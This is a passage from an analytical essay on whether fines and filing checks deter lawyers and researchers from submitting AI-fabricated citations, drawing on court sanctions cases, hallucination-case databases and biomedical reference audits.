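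The Texas law fits the view that only those who knew should answer. Besides requiring intent, it gives companies 60 days to correct a problem, according to the National Law Review. An employer there who knows nothing about the AI behind a score has not broken that law, though federal law still applies. Colorado's law is closer to the fourth view, under which toolmakers would share responsibility. Argento, Gordon and Wang report in *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers* that the law divides liability between developers and employers according to fault and cancels some contract terms that would make one cover the other's liability. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

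In a pending case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, job applicants are trying another way to hold vendors responsible. According to Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026*, they argue that a company producing AI scores about them is subject to the federal law on consumer reports, which also governs credit checks. If they win, applicants could gain the right to see and dispute their scores.

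Illinois also requires employers to tell people when they use AI in recruitment or hiring, according to WashU Law's summary. MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026) reports that Colorado and Connecticut passed notice requirements in 2026. A manager who thinks a candidate's score counts years of experience will not send the notice, so an employer can break these laws because it does not know that AI is involved. Vendors can prevent this by telling every customer that AI produces the score, and employers can ask before they buy.

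## Do penalties make people check?

Judge Aycock fined Ridgeway and McClinton, the local lawyers in *Withers*, although neither had known about the AI. One defence of the fines is that both men had neglected a duty. Another is that signers will look up the cases, whoever wrote the draft, if they know an unchecked citation can cost them money. This second defence relies on a prediction about behaviour that could be wrong.

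### What a fine does to the calculation

Suppose, as before, that looking up the cases in a brief costs $100 of the partner's time, and that one chatbot-drafted brief in fifty contains invented cases. If every such brief drew a $3,000 fine, skipping the check would cost the partner $60 on average, which is less than the cost of checking. Checking would break even at a fine of $5,000, or $10,000 if judges caught only half of the bad briefs.

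An unwitting partner has even less reason to check. If the partner thinks a careful colleague wrote the draft, and that perhaps one such draft in a thousand cites a nonexistent case, a $3,000 fine adds only $3 to the expected cost of not checking. No realistic fine would be large enough to make checking worthwhile on that basis. Penalties could still change the partner's behaviour by creating a habit. A firm might require someone to look up every citation in every brief, or the partner might start treating every draft as possibly machine-written. Lawyers also fear losing clients and facing bar discipline, which probably matter more to many of them than the fine.

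The fines have mostly been small. In the federal Rule 11 cases that Rodriguez collected, individual lawyers paid between $250 and $7,500, and judges made only a few of them pay the other side's legal fees. Some judges ordered training, referred lawyers to their state bars or removed them from the case. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries involving lawyers in a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. Of 587 entries, 158 recorded a payment of more than a dollar, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. The largest sum was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The dollar amounts include both fines and awards of legal fees.

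Judges also disagree about whether to impose any penalty. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeal in which a creditor's lawyer made citation errors and the majority only reminded the lawyer to "exercise care and diligence". Judge Hamilton, dissenting, wanted sanctions like those his court had recently imposed over AI-invented citations.

### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. When the *Mata* story broke in 2023, the software developer Simon Willison expected the publicity to "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. In Willison (2025) he noted that Charlotin already had 116 cases, 20 of them from the month he was writing.

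| Date | Decisions in Charlotin's database |
|---|---|
| May 25, 2025 | 116 |
| December 29, 2025 | 712 |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 |
| November 23, 2026 | 2,334 |

The December figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), which reported that about 90% of those decisions dated from 2025. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts a decision if the judge discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It also includes a few decisions in which the AI use was only alleged. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed or that a judge ignored.

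People without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries that Vaquill counted in October. Most of them have probably never read a sanctions order, and they have no law licence to lose, so the deterrence argument applies mainly to lawyers. US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by October 12. Nobody can use the database to count unwitting signers, because it does not record whether a signer knew about the AI, and about four-fifths of the lawyer entries do not name the tool.

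The worldwide total of cases has recently grown more slowly. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the slowdown mostly to better AI models and tools. He told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered".

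Part of this fall may disappear as he finds more decisions, because the most recent quarters are the least complete. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, so 944 of the 2,334 decisions date from earlier years. The database held only 712 at the end of December 2025, so he seems to have added more than 200 older decisions since then. Of the 150 decisions he added between October 10 and November 23, at most 117 can be from the fourth quarter. Some decline would therefore appear even if the actual number of decisions were steady.

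The barrister Matthew Lee's separate list of confirmed and suspected UK cases grew from 76 on September 3 (Lee 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 on October 28 (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

### Three federal appeals courts

Heather Hersh, a Texas lawyer, filed a reply brief in an appeal about sanctions against a colleague at her firm. A trial judge had found that he sued without properly investigating the client's claims, but the appeal judges cancelled that order, partly because he needed a fuller chance to defend himself. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the Fifth Circuit found 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in Hersh's brief. She first said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases, and admitted using AI only when the judges asked her directly.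 They fined her $2,500 and wrote that they would probably have imposed a lesser penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

The same court had once thought that its existing rules were enough to deter this. In 2024 a committee of its judges drafted a rule requiring anyone filing a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. The court received 13 comments, and many commenters argued that existing rules already required accuracy. The judges dropped the proposal. In February 2026 Chief Judge Elrod wrote that the problem was "getting worse—not better", despite news stories, training courses and warnings from judges. She cited Charlotin's count of 239 cases involving American lawyers, but still concluded that the existing rules were "well equipped" for such cases. Those rules let judges punish lawyers, but that doesn't show whether punishing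 one lawyer makes others check their filings.

In June 2025 a magistrate judge found Hersh reckless in another case but imposed no fine, trusting that she had learned the importance of diligence and candour. She swore that her firm had taken measures to reinforce both. She filed the reply brief about three months later. Wilson, the drafter in *Withers*, also filed more false citations soon after apologising. A warning did not change what either lawyer did, but two cases are weak evidence, and neither lawyer was unwitting.

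The Sixth Circuit's ruling in *United States v. Farris* (April 2026) concerned a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, one of the professional research tools used for the brief in *Lacey*. According to Vaquill, the judges said that the risk of errors remains even with tools from "trusted legal technology providers". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found leading legal research tools gave invented or wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time. So a partner can't safely skip the citation check just because they know the firm has banned ChatGPT and pays for a specialised tool.

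In *Lnu v. Blanche* (June 2026), the Ninth Circuit ordered the lawyers to pay $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and made their firm certify its filings for two years. The lawyers had filed a motion to correct their errors without disclosing the AI use. As in *Fletcher*, the judges wrote that they might have imposed a lighter sanction if the lawyers had been frank.

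Reducing penalties for candour slightly weakens the deterrent against skipping the check. It also gives lawyers a reason to correct a false brief quickly, and an unwitting signer can claim the reduction more easily than an originator because the signer has no AI use to hide. On balance the reduction seems worth keeping, because a penalty for concealment can influence people who already know about an error, whereas a penalty for failing to check has to influence people who suspect nothing.

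### Scientific papers, where penalties are rare

Journals provide a rough comparison, because they seldom act on false references. In the *Lancet* analysis, Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. Their software looked up references that carried a PubMed number. It classed a reference as fabricated if it could not find the title in any database, and as an ordinary error if the paper existed but the reference gave the wrong number. An AI model separated invented titles from ones that authors had shortened.

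CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that 4,046 of 97.1 million references were fabricated, and that these appeared in 2,810 papers. About 9% of the detection system's flags were wrong. The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

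Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, called the findings serious but criticized the researchers for leaving out considerable detail about their methods. The true rate is probably higher, because an invented paper is less likely than a real one to have a PubMed number, and the audit skipped references without one. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a wider set of 111 million references from four large collections of papers and conservatively estimated 146,932 invented citations in 2025.

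False references multiplied both in science, where almost nobody faced a penalty, and in American courts, where judges were imposing fines. This suggests that the spread of chatbots drove both increases. The fines may still have helped, since false references in court might have increased faster without them.

Howard Bauchner proposed that journals retract every paper with an invented reference, partly as a deterrent. He and Frederick Rivara, both former medical journal editors, wrote that such retractions might make authors scrutinise their references more. Topaz prefers corrections for minor cases. In his data, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, and he thinks many were honest mistakes by authors who had not checked a tool's output.

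Better models may shrink the problem before either policy is tested. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past" on November 28. Earlier that month, *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 newer models. In one of the original experiments, from 2023, ChatGPT wrote short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited were fake. Given the same prompts, recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a citation, though some models still did. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads these results as showing that the best models' rate of fake citations is at or near zero.

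This seems to conflict with the 35.3% fabrication rate that Topaz and colleagues measured for models released in 2026, but the tasks were different. A model writing a literature review can cite famous papers, while in the Topaz test it had to supply the one reference missing from a passage. A lawyer's request for a decision on an unusual point is closer to the Topaz test. Queen and Zou also found that fabrication in niche subjects had decreased in newer models but had not disappeared.

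### A comparison that would separate the causes

Rodriguez takes the growing number of cases as a sign that Rule 11 does not deter. But the count would also rise if more lawyers used AI, if judges and opponents got better at spotting false citations, or if judges wrote about them more often. All three have probably happened, and use has certainly grown. In a 2025 survey that Rodriguez cites, 54% of lawyers at private US firms used generative AI at work. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites another survey, in which 96% of summer associates did so in 2026, up from 80% a year before.

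The recent fall is just as hard to interpret. Lawyers may be checking more, models may be inventing less, or judges may have stopped writing about the error because it no longer surprises them.

Researchers could get a better answer by sampling briefs instead of decisions. They would take a random set of lawyers' filings from each month, run every citation through a legal database, and calculate the share of briefs that cite a nonexistent case. This would remove the effects of detection and reporting, because they would check every brief the same way. To rule out the effects of wider AI use and better models, they would also need to compare lawyers who work in the same month with the same tools but face different penalties.

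American federal courts provide something close to a randomized experiment on this question. Many of them assign cases to judges at random, and some judges have issued orders about checking AI output while others in the same court have not. If lawyers before the judges with orders filed fewer false citations, the orders would be the likely reason. Comparing the Second Circuit, which uses a bad-faith test, with other circuits would give weaker evidence, because New York lawyers differ from lawyers elsewhere in other ways.

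The study would have to be large. If one brief in 500 cites an invented case and strict orders halve that rate, researchers would need roughly 23,500 briefs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Software makes a study of that size possible, though obtaining the briefs would be expensive. Researchers could also count mistakes made by hand, such as a mistyped page number. Better models would not correct those, so if they also became less common, lawyers would probably be checking more.

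To study unwitting signers in particular, the researchers would need to find out who drafted each brief and what the signer knew. Court files usually record neither.

### Checks at the door

An institution need not rely on fear of penalties if it can stop false material when it arrives. The Upper Tribunal has a claim form on which the filer confirms that the cited authorities exist. UNC Law Library reports that one American state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

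These questions suit an unwitting partner much better than the certificate that the Fifth Circuit rejected. A partner who did not know about the chatbot could have honestly signed that certificate without checking anything. A partner asked whether the cases exist can look them up, whoever or whatever wrote the draft. But a lawyer who signs briefs without opening the cases may also tick a box without checking.

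Automated checks do not depend on the sender's honesty. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it is investing in technology and specialist staff to catch doubtful references. It returns papers with such references to the author, and usually rejects a paper if more than a small proportion of its references are doubtful. PLOS, another publisher, said it was exploring ways to screen the references in all its submissions. Authors can also run such checks themselves. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* describes CiteAudit, a free tool that checks up to 500 citations a day. In one example it flagged two of 34 references as unverifiable, for faults as small as a title that did not quite match. After flags like these, it is sensible to return the paper with a question rather than punish the author without asking.

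Courts could do the same. Free Law Project, the nonprofit Hicks writes for, offers free tools for checking citations against court records. If software rejected every brief that cited a case that can't be found, fake citations would almost certainly be caught, and the size of the fine would hardly matter.

| Check | Who does the work | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation on a form | The signer | Cases that a careless signer never looked up |
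| Automated search | The institution | Real cases or papers that the text misdescribes |
| Copies of every authority | Whoever prepares the document | Misdescriptions, if nobody reads the copies, and forged copies |

A copy of a decision can be fake. Charlotin records that when Judge Castel demanded the decisions cited in *Mata*, the lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had also written. A link to an official or commercial database is therefore safer than a pasted document.

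### Real cases, wrongly described

A search for nonexistent cases would have found nothing wrong with Hersh's brief. Of her 16 fabricated quotations, 15 were attributed to real decisions and one to the opponent's brief. She also cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a sanctions award that the decision affirmed. Elrod wrote that the problem now often appears as false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* likewise calls wholly invented cases the easiest errors to catch.

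The same is true in science. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that invented references are the "tip of the iceberg". He said inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations are a bigger problem, and that researchers are far from being able to detect them.

Errors of this kind could also make Charlotin's case counts misleading. If fines and filing checks remove invented cases but leave misdescribed ones, the counts could fall while judges still read wrong statements of law. The lawyer's partial correction in *Leiske* had that effect on a small scale.

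Software can search a decision for quoted words, but someone has to read the decision to judge whether it supports the argument. For a long brief, that takes hours. Rodriguez also proposes giving judges more freedom to compensate parties harmed by a Rule 11 violation, which would pay opponents for the reading that exposes a false description. He would have the rule's drafters spell out what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves. That would help unwitting signers only if the inquiry covered every authority in a brief, because a duty limited to AI output would not require a partner to check a draft that seems to be a colleague's own work.

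Courts could make that check much shorter by requiring whoever drafts a brief to attach the relevant page of each decision and mark the supporting sentence. The partner could then compare nine sentences with nine claims before signing.
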